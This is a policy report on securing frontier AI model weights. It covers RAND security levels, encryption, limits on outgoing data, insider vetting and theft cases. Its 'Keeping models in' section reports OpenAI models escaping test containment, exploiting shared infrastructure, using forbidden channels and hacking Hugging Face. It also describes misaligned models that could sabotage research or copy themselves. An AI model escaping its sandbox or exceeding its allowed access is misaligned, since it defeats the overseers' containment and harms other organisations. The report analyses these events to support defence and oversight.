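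RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 routes to the weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker. RAND then generally assigned each defence to the lowest security level at which attackers could plausibly use the route it blocks. Because a thief needs only one working route, spending more to block one does not make up for neglecting another.

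RAND's security levels rest mostly on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's best operation. RAND calls its lists of controls rough benchmarks, not a compliance standard. It also judged in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5.

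Attackers have also changed since then. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can already find zero-days and build working attacks with them. RAND assumed that mainly states would have large stocks of zero-days. A company that meets SL3 as RAND wrote it may no longer be safe from the criminal groups that level was meant to stop.

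### Finding the copies and limiting access

A security team should start by listing every copy of the weights, because one forgotten copy can make every other precaution pointless. Copies exist wherever the company trains, studies or runs the model, in checkpoints and backups, and sometimes on customers' premises. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the head of an industry project on SL5 said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops. Keeping them there would fail even SL2.

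The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices, which sets out what the industry body's member companies broadly agree on, recommends thorough backups so that a company can recover from tampering or loss. A developer can reasonably keep a few backups, but each needs the same protection as the copy in daily use.

Making the list takes researchers little time, but they lose more when they can no longer copy a model whenever they want to try something. At SL3, several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve each new full copy.

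The next step is to reduce the number of people and programs that can reach the weights. The Frontier Model Forum recommends "least privilege", giving each user or program only the access its work requires. It also advises requiring two or more administrators for security-critical tasks and never granting access solely because a user or program is on the company's network.

At security level 3 (SL3), RAND recommends that no more than 20 people be able to copy the weights and no more than 50 have direct access to them on an isolated network. Up to 100 could run their own code on the weights through a system that limits what comes out. Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is limited to a few dozen people or fewer, while others called reducing access that far unnecessary or unworkable.

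Better software can ease the conflict. Most researchers need to use the weights but not read them, so a company can let them submit inputs and receive results through a restricted program. Such programs need careful review, because even a function that returns one weight per request could let someone rebuild the model by calling it a trillion times.

Restricting access to weights makes work much harder for researchers who study models' internals. RAND notes that popular debugging and interpretability tools break the SL3 rules because they give users full access to the weights. A developer that tightens access without building replacement tools may slow its own safety research. An isolated room where researchers can use any tool is a good compromise, but it is expensive and hard to provide for many people.

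### Encrypting the weights

Encrypting stored weights is cheap and barely slows research. The Frontier Model Forum recommends strong standard encryption for models in storage and in transit, and RAND asks for 256-bit encryption from Security Level 2 (SL2) upwards. Encryption protects the weights if someone steals a disk or intercepts a file, but not if the intruder also obtains the key, so the keys need at least as much protection as the weights.

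Weights are harder to protect while in use, because a chip normally has to decrypt them to compute with them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted data in a sealed part of the hardware that the rest of the machine cannot read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, though in 2024 it was not ready for full use on AI chips.

Hardware protection for model weights still had gaps in 2026. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor to help isolate data, and the makers of such chips do not claim that the chips resist physical attack. An attacker might also combine permitted operations to extract data that no single operation would leak.

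In RAND's version, the sealed hardware runs only code that the company has audited and signed in advance. This suits a finished product, which runs the same code for months, much better than research, where researchers may rewrite their code several times a day.

### Capping outgoing data

Because model weights are so large, a defender can make them slower to steal by limiting how fast data can leave. A model with one trillion parameters stored at one byte each occupies 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second, a thief could send it out in about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit (a million bits) a second, the same theft would take about 93 days, giving the security team much more time to notice.

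The thief may not need the whole file. RAND warns that models still work fairly well with each weight rounded to 4 bits, which would cut the 93 days to 46. In models that use only some of their parts for each answer, a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. RAND therefore advises defenders to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size.

| Limit, set for a 1-terabyte model | Time to take 1 terabyte | Time to take 100 gigabytes |
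|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND's SL5 limit) | 20 months | 2 months |
| 5% of the weights a year (RAND's SL4 example) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the weights a year (one option at SL3) | 100 years | 10 years |

The SL5 limit looks looser than the SL4 limit because it is a fixed amount, while the SL4 limit depends on the model's size. The two are equal for a 12-terabyte model. At SL5, several people must also review and approve anything that leaves. The SL3 limit covers only researchers who run their own code on the weights. The SL4 limit covers every connection, and hardware enforces it, for example through cables with limited capacity, so an intruder who controls all the software still can't send data any faster.

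A developer should set a limit on the total data staff can take out before dividing it into individual allowances. RAND suggests, as an example, giving each researcher 1 gigabyte a month and allowing up to 50 accounts. If all 50 used their full allowance, they could take out 600 gigabytes a year. That is 60% of a 1-terabyte model, far above the 1% figure given in the same passage. Keeping the yearly total to 1% would leave each researcher about 17 megabytes a month.

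RAND's experts disagreed sharply about caps. Some thought they could prevent theft with little harm to legitimate work, while others called them both ineffective and severely damaging. A cap of 5% a year on a 1-terabyte model allows only about 1,600 bytes a second. At roughly four bytes of text per token, that is 400 tokens a second, enough to serve about 13 customers at 30 tokens a second each. Compression would help, but a service with millions of users would still need a looser cap or many separately capped copies. A thief who broke into several copies could take a different piece of the model from each.

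Caps are more practical for a model that a company uses only for its own research, although researchers often want large records of what happens inside the model. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results next to the weights and sending out only summaries. Researchers would then have to decide in advance what they want to see, and run the experiment again if they chose badly.

Even a strict cap on outgoing data leaves other ways to steal a model. A thief could carry out a disk or find a copy behind a different connection. A competitor can pay for access and train an imitation on the model's answers, which leave through the same channel as other customers' answers. A cap also does little to protect research secrets, since sending a page that describes a new training method takes a fraction of a second at 1 megabit a second. Caps work only while dangerous models are large. At the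 same speed, a thief could send out a 10-gigabyte model with the same abilities in under a day.

### Monitoring, testing and rehearsing

If weights leak slowly, a company that is monitoring for leaks has time to respond. From SL2 upward, RAND asks companies to record every sensitive use of the weights in logs that nobody can edit. At SL3, software also flags unusual behaviour, such as a jump in outgoing data, and staff check a sample of the traffic by hand. The software should add up activity across accounts, because a careful thief will spread the theft among many of them.

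Monitoring slows research less than restricted access does, unless the company adds waiting periods. At SL4, a change to the code that handles the weights must wait at least 24 hours so that several people can look at it. The delay stops an intruder from using stolen accounts to propose and approve a change overnight. But an engineer who needs five successive changes to fix a fault would wait at least five days.

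The company then pays outsiders to attack its systems. SL2 requires an accredited firm to try to break in. At SL3, an elite team also gets the system's design, its code and an employee's login, so that it can test what an insider or a successful intruder could do. At SL4, the company also runs a program alongside the weights that repeatedly tries to send a message to the internet. If a message arrives, the isolation has failed. The tests take up engineers' time, mostly in fixing the flaws they find, and the company has to trust the testers with details that a thief would want.

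The Frontier Model Forum also recommends searching regularly for signs that an intruder is already inside. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, so a company that has never noticed a theft has only weak evidence that none has happened.

Finally, a company should rehearse its response to security incidents. The Frontier Model Forum asks for plans that cover detecting an incident, alerting the right people, containing the damage and restoring operations. Stolen weights cannot be made secret again, so the most useful measurement in a drill is the time between the first alert and someone cutting the connection. If the weights are being copied out at 1 gigabit a second, three hours is too long. A realistic drill may mean stopping a training run or part of the public service, so the company has to decide beforehand who can order that. At SL4, RAND would give the security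 team this kind of authority, even against the wishes of product managers and senior executives.

### Preparing for SL5

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is the most detailed attempt so far to turn RAND's top level into a design. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, its participants include decision-makers from AI companies, data-centre operators and chip suppliers. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

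Its draft assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It is meant mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, whose best model may be worth more for internal use than as a product. Such a company could more easily accept a network with no connection to the outside world.

Within that network, the weights sit in smaller "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Only programs that need access to the weights run there, and only after the company has tested and signed them. Each building follows American government rules for rooms that hold classified information, including shielding against stray radio signals.

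This design could slow research a great deal. Two enclaves cannot share a direct network link, so anything too large for the cap has to travel between them on encrypted disks. Training one model across several sites normally requires frequent exchanges of large updates, and the draft acknowledges that such training may become infeasible. It offers a speculative alternative in which sites exchange updates once a day by disk. It also raises the question of whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough, which would remove much of the problem.

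RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built centres for running finished models, with hardware that lets data pass in only one direction and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as designed. The centres would have limited connectivity and fixed software, which is easier to accept when nobody is still changing the model.

Nobody has yet shown that a company can work this way at full scale, and parts of the design depend on chips that don't exist. But new buildings and chips take years, so a company that waits until it needs SL5 will have started too late. Preparing now seems sensible even for a developer that doubts it will ever use the full design, provided it starts with what is hard to add later, such as buildings and chip features.

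### When the developer publishes the weights

Meta has published the weights of some of its models. RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model has no value once anyone can download it. The company no longer needs to track copies of that model, restrict who can read them or cap outgoing data to protect them. Publishing weights is as hard to reverse as a theft, so the decision to publish deserves at least as much scrutiny as any security measure.

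A company that plans to publish a model's weights needs to guard them as carefully as any others until the release date, because it may still decide not to publish after seeing test results. RAND cites a 2023 press report that a Meta model had leaked online. Users also need a way to check that their copy is genuine, such as a digital signature, since an attacker could offer an altered version. After the release, the company still needs to protect its training methods, unreleased models and internal systems.

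### What companies claim

Anthropic has made the clearest public claim. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Under these controls, two people must approve access to weights, and staff computers may run only approved programs. Anthropic had also begun to limit the rate at which data could leave its systems. It called these limits "preliminary" and did not disclose the rate, but said that putting them in place had taught it how data flowed out. Anthropic's full report on the standard adds that the first version "will almost certainly not be perfect".

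Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 have similar names and overlap a good deal, but meeting one does not prove that a company meets the other. ASL-3 covers criminals, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and untargeted state campaigns, but not sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. That exclusion alone doesn't put Anthropic below SL3, because RAND leaves most state operations to SL4 and SL5. The unpublished cap and the number of people with access matter more for the comparison.

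*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, challenges the company's claim that it meets its security standard. One difficulty is whether the standard requires protection against employees of partner companies who can physically reach the machines but have no permission to use the weights. If it does, Anthropic's claim depends partly on its partners' security. Outsiders cannot tell whether the claim is true without knowing how the company checked those partners.

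The security levels of OpenAI and Google are harder to determine. OpenAI has described particular measures for Astra, but even sound measures may not show which attackers the whole system would stop. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends RAND levels for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities. Outsiders can hold the company to those levels, but the recommendation isn't evidence that the company has met them. The head of the SL5 Task Force said in the FAR.AI talk that the companies' levels were not publicly stated anywhere.

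| Company | What it has said | What would help confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It applied ASL-3 security to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 | An outside audit of the controls, including those at partners, and the cap as a share of model size |
| OpenAI | It encrypted saved copies of Astra and monitored internal runs that used tools | The number of copies and of people with access, and results from an outside attack team |
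| Google | Its framework recommends RAND levels for certain capabilities | A dated statement of the level reached, with an auditor's opinion |

Without revealing much about its weak points, a company could publish the share of its weights that can be transferred out of its systems in a year, the number of people who can copy them and the date of the last outside attack test. The testers' summary should give the access they had, how long they worked and whether they reached the weights or a dummy file standing in for them. General security certificates are worth having, but they usually cover ordinary business systems and don't show that anyone tried to steal a model as a test.

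Security claims also go out of date. Anthropic's announcement concerned a model from May 2025, and the company has since released much more capable models, which thieves will want more. Auditors would have to repeat their checks for new models and data centres. RAND treats such checking as one of the foundations of effective security rules in other industries. The White House accord of September 2026 does not require its outside auditors to check protection against theft. The shortage of public evidence probably helps explain why outside graders give companies low scores in this area.

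### Keeping models in

The controls described so far mostly assume that the attacker is a person trying to get in, but a developer's own models can also breach its systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case from July 2026, when the company was testing several models' hacking skills with some of their safeguards reduced. The models got past the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased OpenAI research model was mainly responsible.

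Four months earlier, Thiergart and colleagues had already described misaligned models as a form of insider threat, since they might sabotage research or copy themselves elsewhere. The researchers expected defences against states to provide much of the protection, and left AI-specific measures for a later draft. Isolation and good logs help against both states and misaligned models. But a model under test already runs on the company's machines, and the company has often given it tools and told it to look for weaknesses.

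This makes a data cap much less useful. A cap low enough to protect a terabyte of weights may still let through the few kilobytes that an agent needs to attack another system. At RAND's example rate of 400 kilobytes an hour, an agent could send out a 20-kilobyte program in three minutes. A risky test must therefore run with no outside connection, or with a very short list of permitted destinations. Researchers then have to copy in all the software and data they need beforehand, and stop to bring in anything they forgot.

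The test machines also need to be separate from the company's other systems. OpenAI reported that its models had exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and communicated through channels they were not allowed to use. Sharing equipment saves money and time, but it gives a model that escapes one test a route into the rest of the company's systems. The security team must also monitor many runs together, because activity that looks minor in one run may be part of a larger pattern.

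Better detection alone would not have been enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and breaking out of test environments. A company needs a rule that stops a test automatically after certain alerts, and a named person who decides whether it may resume. False alarms would interrupt some useful work, but that is a small drawback when the tests involve models that can break into other organisations.

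OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets out a plan covering security and containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Some changes were already in place when Astra launched a week later, including the monitoring and the alignment test for internal use that Astra's system card describes. OpenAI had also paused some training.

OpenAI also reported, in results quoted by the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions used in the public ChatGPT product. That is good news for customers, but hacking tests deliberately remove some of those protections, so the containment has to work without them. When OpenAI ran its automatic review system on records from the incident, it found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.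 Whether this would have stopped the attack depends on how quickly someone acted on the flags and how many false alarms they had to handle at the same time.

Outsiders have examined part of the incident. In a notice first published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of what the models had done, and asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The missed warnings began weeks before the breach, so the public must rely on OpenAI's own account for much of that period. Fifteen state attorneys general had asked the company for more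 details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena two days before the reports came out.

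## Vetting staff and limiting insider access

A frontier developer can reduce the risk from insiders by vetting staff before and during employment, and by limiting what each person can access. Both are worth doing, but the arithmetic and the known cases suggest that access limits reduce the risk more.

### The steps in order

A developer begins by ranking roles by how much damage the person in each could do. Seniority is a poor guide, because a junior administrator who can grant access to the model weights belongs in the top tier. The ranking should include contractors and partner firms' staff who have physical access to the machines.

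Before hiring someone, the company confirms the person's identity, qualifications and past jobs, checks for criminal convictions where the law allows, and asks about outside work, investments and ties to competitors or foreign governments. Identity checks are especially important for remote staff, since American prosecutors have brought several cases over North Koreans who got technology jobs under false names. Questions about conflicts of interest are useful even when people lie, because a false answer gives the company grounds to act later without proving theft.

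New staff get access in tiers, starting with what their current project requires. The Frontier Model Forum recommends dividing tasks among teams so that no single team can carry out an operation affecting a whole system. It also advises against permanent passwords and keys. For example, a researcher might have access to one model for a three-month project and lose it automatically when the project ends.

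The most sensitive actions, such as copying weights or switching off logs, should require two people. The second person has to feel free to refuse the request and has to read it closely enough to understand it, which an administrator who approves 40 requests a day probably isn't doing.

The Forum recommends detecting misuse by recording what staff do, flagging unusual activity, labelling sensitive files and training employees to notice warning signs in colleagues. Labels help monitoring software tell trade secrets from ordinary documents. Monitoring should also cover AI agents that run under an employee's login. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) expect that security staff will have to guard against harmful AI insiders as well as human ones.

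After being hired, an employee may fall into debt, start a company or come to resent a manager. The developer should therefore repeat its checks on top-tier staff, perhaps once a year and at every change of role, and review their permissions at the same time.

When an employee leaves, the company closes the accounts, collects the badge and equipment, and looks through recent downloads. Starting when the person resigns is safer than waiting until the last day, but cutting off all access at once makes it hard to hand over unfinished work.

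Developers have confirmed only some of these steps in public. A company may well take a step marked "unconfirmed" without announcing it.

| Step | Who recommends it | What developers have confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Rank roles by reach | UK government | Unconfirmed |
| Check people before hiring | UK government | Unconfirmed in any detail |
| Grant access in tiers | Frontier Model Forum, RAND | General agreement among the Forum's members |
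| Require two people | Frontier Model Forum, RAND | Anthropic, for access to weights |
| Monitor use | Frontier Model Forum, RAND, UK government | Partly: court papers refer to records of staff activity at Google and OpenAI |
| Recheck over time | UK government | Unconfirmed |
| Remove access on departure | Frontier Model Forum, through up-to-date access records | Partly: accounts of particular dismissals at OpenAI |

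The Forum's brief does not list background checks among its measures against insiders. It does recommend drawing on ISO 27001, an international security standard that includes a control on screening job candidates. A certified company has therefore probably done some checking, but the certificate does not show which checks it ran or on whom. OpenAI's statement about a 2026 arrest, reproduced in Quinn's *Saudi OpenAI employee charged with bugging ChatGPT owner's headquarters*, is just as general, saying that the company's security programme covers threats "from insider risks to cybercriminals to nation states".

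### The base-rate problem

Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff, 5 of whom are malicious. Its vetting process flags 90% of malicious people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

- Malicious people flagged: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5
- Others flagged: 4,995 × 0.05 ≈ 249.8
- Malicious share of those flagged: 4.5 ÷ 254.3 ≈ 1.8%

The company would suspect about 254 people, more than 98% of whom would have done nothing wrong. Even if it dismissed them all, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of the five had passed the screen.

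For half of the flagged people to be malicious, the screen's rate of false flags would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%. The company could instead give the 254 flagged people a second check of the same quality. That would leave about 17 people, of whom 4 would be malicious, but the two checks together would catch only 81% of malicious staff. This calculation assumes that the checks make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both use the same records.

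A company can limit access without knowing who is malicious. Suppose only 50 of its 5,000 staff can reach the weights directly, the maximum number RAND suggests at SL3. If malicious staff are no more likely than others to be among those 50, each has at most a 1% chance of having direct access.

| Measure | Average number of malicious people with access |
|---|---|
| Everyone has access, no screen | 5 |
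| Everyone has access except those flagged | 0.5 |
| 50 people have access, no screen | 0.05 |
| 50 people have access, all of whom passed the screen | 0.005 |

Requiring two people for each copy reduces the risk further. The group of 50 has about a 5% chance of including at least one of the five malicious employees, but only about a 0.1% chance of including two who could approve each other's requests.

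In practice, limiting access protects less well, because a determined thief will apply for a job in the top tier and may trick an honest colleague into approving a request. But limiting access also makes screening more useful. Applied to 50 people, the same screen wrongly flags two or three, few enough for an investigator to examine each case properly before anyone faces consequences.

### Evidence on screening from elsewhere

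The 90% figure is generous. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council considered a similar example of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. If the test were adjusted to fail fewer innocent people, only about 40 people would fail, but eight of the spies would pass. The council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough to justify relying on them to screen employees, although it accepted that they might deter some people or prompt admissions. US federal law bars most private employers from using polygraphs on job applicants.

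Criminal records are also a weak guide to who will become an insider threat. *Insider Threat Study: Computer System Sabotage in Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, a 2005 study by the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University, found that about 30% of 49 insiders who had sabotaged computer systems had been arrested before. By common estimates, roughly a third of American adults have a criminal record, so an arrest would barely have distinguished these insiders from their colleagues. The study found more promising signs in events at work. Most of the saboteurs acted after a setback such as a dismissal or a dispute, and more than half no longer worked for the organisation when they attacked it.

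These cases suggest that a developer gains more from closing accounts promptly and noticing grievances than from investigating candidates for longer before hiring. However, they are only the ones that came to light, mostly in the 1990s and early 2000s, and sabotage may differ from theft.

### What failed in the known cases

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train large models, and a 2025 indictment put their number at more than 1,000. Prosecutors alleged that he copied the material into Apple Notes and converted it to PDFs to avoid detection, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*.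 Google confronted him in December 2023, seven months after the uploads ended.

A check before hiring could hardly have caught the plan of Ding, a Google engineer, because it seems to have begun three years after he was hired. Google's monitoring failed to stop him from sending confidential material to a personal account for a year. Its controls on conflicts of interest also failed. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, Ding did not tell Google about his links with two Chinese companies, one of which he founded, and had an intern use his badge to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China. Comparing badge records with login locations might have exposed his absence.

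A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew he would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison for the thefts. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. A company that vets staff only to find agents of foreign states may miss an employee who would steal secrets to start a business.

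xAI's dispute with Xuechen Li concerns departure. In August 2025 the company sued Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage shortly before resigning, and that he had accepted a job at OpenAI. If that is right, xAI's laptop controls failed when a departing employee was most likely to take something.

xAI also sued OpenAI. A federal judge dismissed that case on 15 June 2026, finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). The dismissal was with prejudice, as noted by Chen (2026), in *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*, so xAI cannot bring the same claim again. The ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct, and a developer that loses secrets can't count on recovering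 the damage from the thief's next employer.

In the third case, an OpenAI engineer allegedly stole information by recording conversations. An employee found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room around 30 September 2026, and the FBI arrested the engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October. He was not authorised to enter the room, but cameras recorded him near it several times, and he allegedly went in to retrieve the device, according to Mint's *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*. Prosecutors later said they had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September on his computer, and a photograph of a confidential term sheet on his phone (The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026)).

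Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to the single charge of intercepting conversations and denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors point to his frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. His lawyer replied that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. On 24 November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026).

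If the allegations are true, physical access control failed, because someone without permission could enter the room and leave equipment there. Monitoring may have failed too. According to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, investigators reported that Alfozan had used an internal OpenAI tool to look up the company's meetings with a Saudi ministry and a Saudi state AI company. Such searches would justify questioning an engineer, though he might have an innocent reason for them. OpenAI had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, but controls on weights would not stop someone from recording a meeting about how the company trains its models.

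### Legal limits

In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when an employer buys a background report from an outside firm. The employer must tell the candidate in a separate document and get written permission. It must also give the candidate a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters, bars most employers from asking about convictions before making a conditional offer.

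Federal law prohibits employers from discriminating by national origin, and immigration law separately limits discrimination by citizenship status, except where a law or government contract requires citizenship. Export rules can also require a licence before a company shares certain technology with some foreign staff. But a developer cannot hire only citizens just because it considers its secrets valuable.

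Some campaigners want closer scrutiny of foreign staff. In Mint's *AI national security threat*, the chair of the advocacy group Humans First called the sensitive information these companies hold a national security threat. Nationality is a poor way to identify malicious staff, although Ding and Alfozan were both foreign nationals with permanent residence. If half of the 5,000 staff in the earlier example were foreign nationals, including all five malicious people, flagging people by nationality would pick out 2,495 innocent employees. It would also miss any citizen whom a rival or a foreign state had bribed.

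Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue for vetting based on risk, which would let American companies keep recruiting the world's best researchers. This seems better than vetting by nationality. A company can ask everyone in a sensitive role about outside employers, foreign government contacts and large debts, and investigate the answers. Asking only its Chinese or Saudi staff would invite a discrimination claim and produce less information.

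American employers have wide freedom to monitor their own computers and accounts, though some states, including New York, require written notice. Monitoring employees' personal phones is more difficult. California generally bars employers from demanding access to personal accounts and messages, except for material they reasonably believe is relevant to a misconduct investigation.

The European Union gives employees more protection. Under its General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis for collecting staff data and must collect no more than the purpose requires. An employee's consent is seldom enough, because few people feel free to refuse their employer. A private company may process criminal records only where EU or national law authorises it, so a check that is routine in one country may be unlawful in another. In Germany, works councils also have a say over technology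 that can monitor staff. A developer with offices in several countries will probably have to use different checks for the same job or limit the most sensitive access to places where it can do the checks it wants. The EU's code for general-purpose models also includes vetting terms, which companies must apply within these limits.

### Secrecy and dissent

Rules against leaks can also discourage staff from telling outsiders about dangers. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had been raising concerns about new model designs that might make systems harder to understand or control. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

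OpenAI suspected three researchers of leaking information about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had used disappearing messages with him on Signal. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

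OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a 9 October statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders claimed that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter, and denied that raising safety concerns had played any part in the dismissals. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for firing them.

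The researchers say they never shared confidential information with outsiders and received no written explanation of what they had mishandled. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that they describe different reasons for their dismissals. OpenAI told Korbak the problem was how he communicated with METR, though he says communicating with METR was his job. Balesni was told he had talked too much to outside safety organisations.

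The reason given in Wang's case was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI gave her this access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself. If her account is accurate, the company failed to take the basic step of removing access that an employee no longer needed. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to the press.

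The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI may be unable to describe the breach without revealing more of what it wants to protect. But a company that had punished critics would probably say much the same, so its denial gives the remaining staff little reassurance. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in the dispute, but the fear is plausible. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, also expects people to speak less freely, whatever the truth about the dismissals.

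That would harm security as well as safety research, because companies depend on staff to report suspicious behaviour and their own mistakes. Someone who opens a malicious email is less likely to report it after seeing a colleague lose her job for doing the same.

Clear rules would help both sides. When Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access", it told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architecture. Employees can follow a rule like that, but it also prevents METR from seeing some of the design choices that worried the OpenAI researchers. A developer could also name the messaging apps that staff may use with outside evaluators, and give written reasons for any dismissal. If those reasons are secret, someone outside the management chain could review them in confidence. Whistleblower laws add some protection beyond company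 policy, but they do not cover every disagreement about safety.

### Government clearances

Government vetting would reduce some of the weaknesses of private vetting. Investigators for an American security clearance may look into a person's finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and criminal conduct, and interview friends and neighbours, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. They can also consult intelligence records closed to private employers. Cleared staff can receive classified warnings about foreign spies, which is a strong reason to clear at least a few people on a developer's security team.

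Security clearances are slow to obtain, however. In early 2025, the fastest 90% of initial Top Secret clearances took 206 days on average, against a goal of 114. An official at the agency responsible for many of these investigations says AI is cutting checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). Even if this holds for whole investigations, faster checks are not necessarily more accurate. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames held a clearance and passed two polygraphs while spying for Moscow, and Edward Snowden held a clearance when he copied files from the National Security Agency.

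Requiring clearances would also exclude some of developers' best people, since the United States normally grants them only to citizens, and would give the government influence over whom a company can employ. An administration annoyed by a researcher's public criticism could withdraw that person's clearance, and the researcher would then lose their job. After the events of October, staff who already hesitate to criticise their employer would have to worry about the government as well.

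Requiring clearances for all 5,000 people in the example would therefore be hard to justify. The case is stronger for senior security staff and perhaps the 20 or so people who can copy the weights of the most dangerous models. Even then, a developer would have to move non-citizens out of those roles or negotiate exceptions for them, and still require two-person approval for cleared staff.

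## Funding safety research

Promises to fund safety research are hard to check because many kinds of work can count towards them, they are stated in different units, and usually only the company has the figures. The White House commitments of 2023, for example, specified no amount.

### What a company can give

A company can support safety research with money, computing time, staff or access to its models. Money is the easiest to check, because a grant's recipient can confirm that it arrived. An assessor still has to find out whether the company has paid the sum or only pledged it, and how many years it covers.

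Computing time is naturally measured in chip-hours, but companies tend to announce its value in dollars. If an hour on an AI chip rents for $2, a $50 million pledge buys 25 million chip-hours, enough to keep about 2,850 chips busy for a year. If the price falls to $1, the same pledge buys twice as much. A company that makes or owns the chips may also value the time at the rental price, even though it pays much less. A guaranteed block of a thousand chips for a month is worth more to researchers than the same number of chip-hours scattered over nights and weekends.

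Counts of safety staff depend on job titles. An engineer who spends one day a week on safety tests should count as a fifth of a full-time position. A headcount also doesn't show whether beginners have replaced senior researchers.

Model access costs a developer little money, but outsiders often can't get it anywhere else. The value of this access depends on which version they can use, for how long, and whether they can read the model's written reasoning. A list of organisations with access to GPT-6 Astra would not show that Apollo had it for only three days.

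No sensible exchange rate connects these units, so a company should report each one separately.

### What counts as safety research

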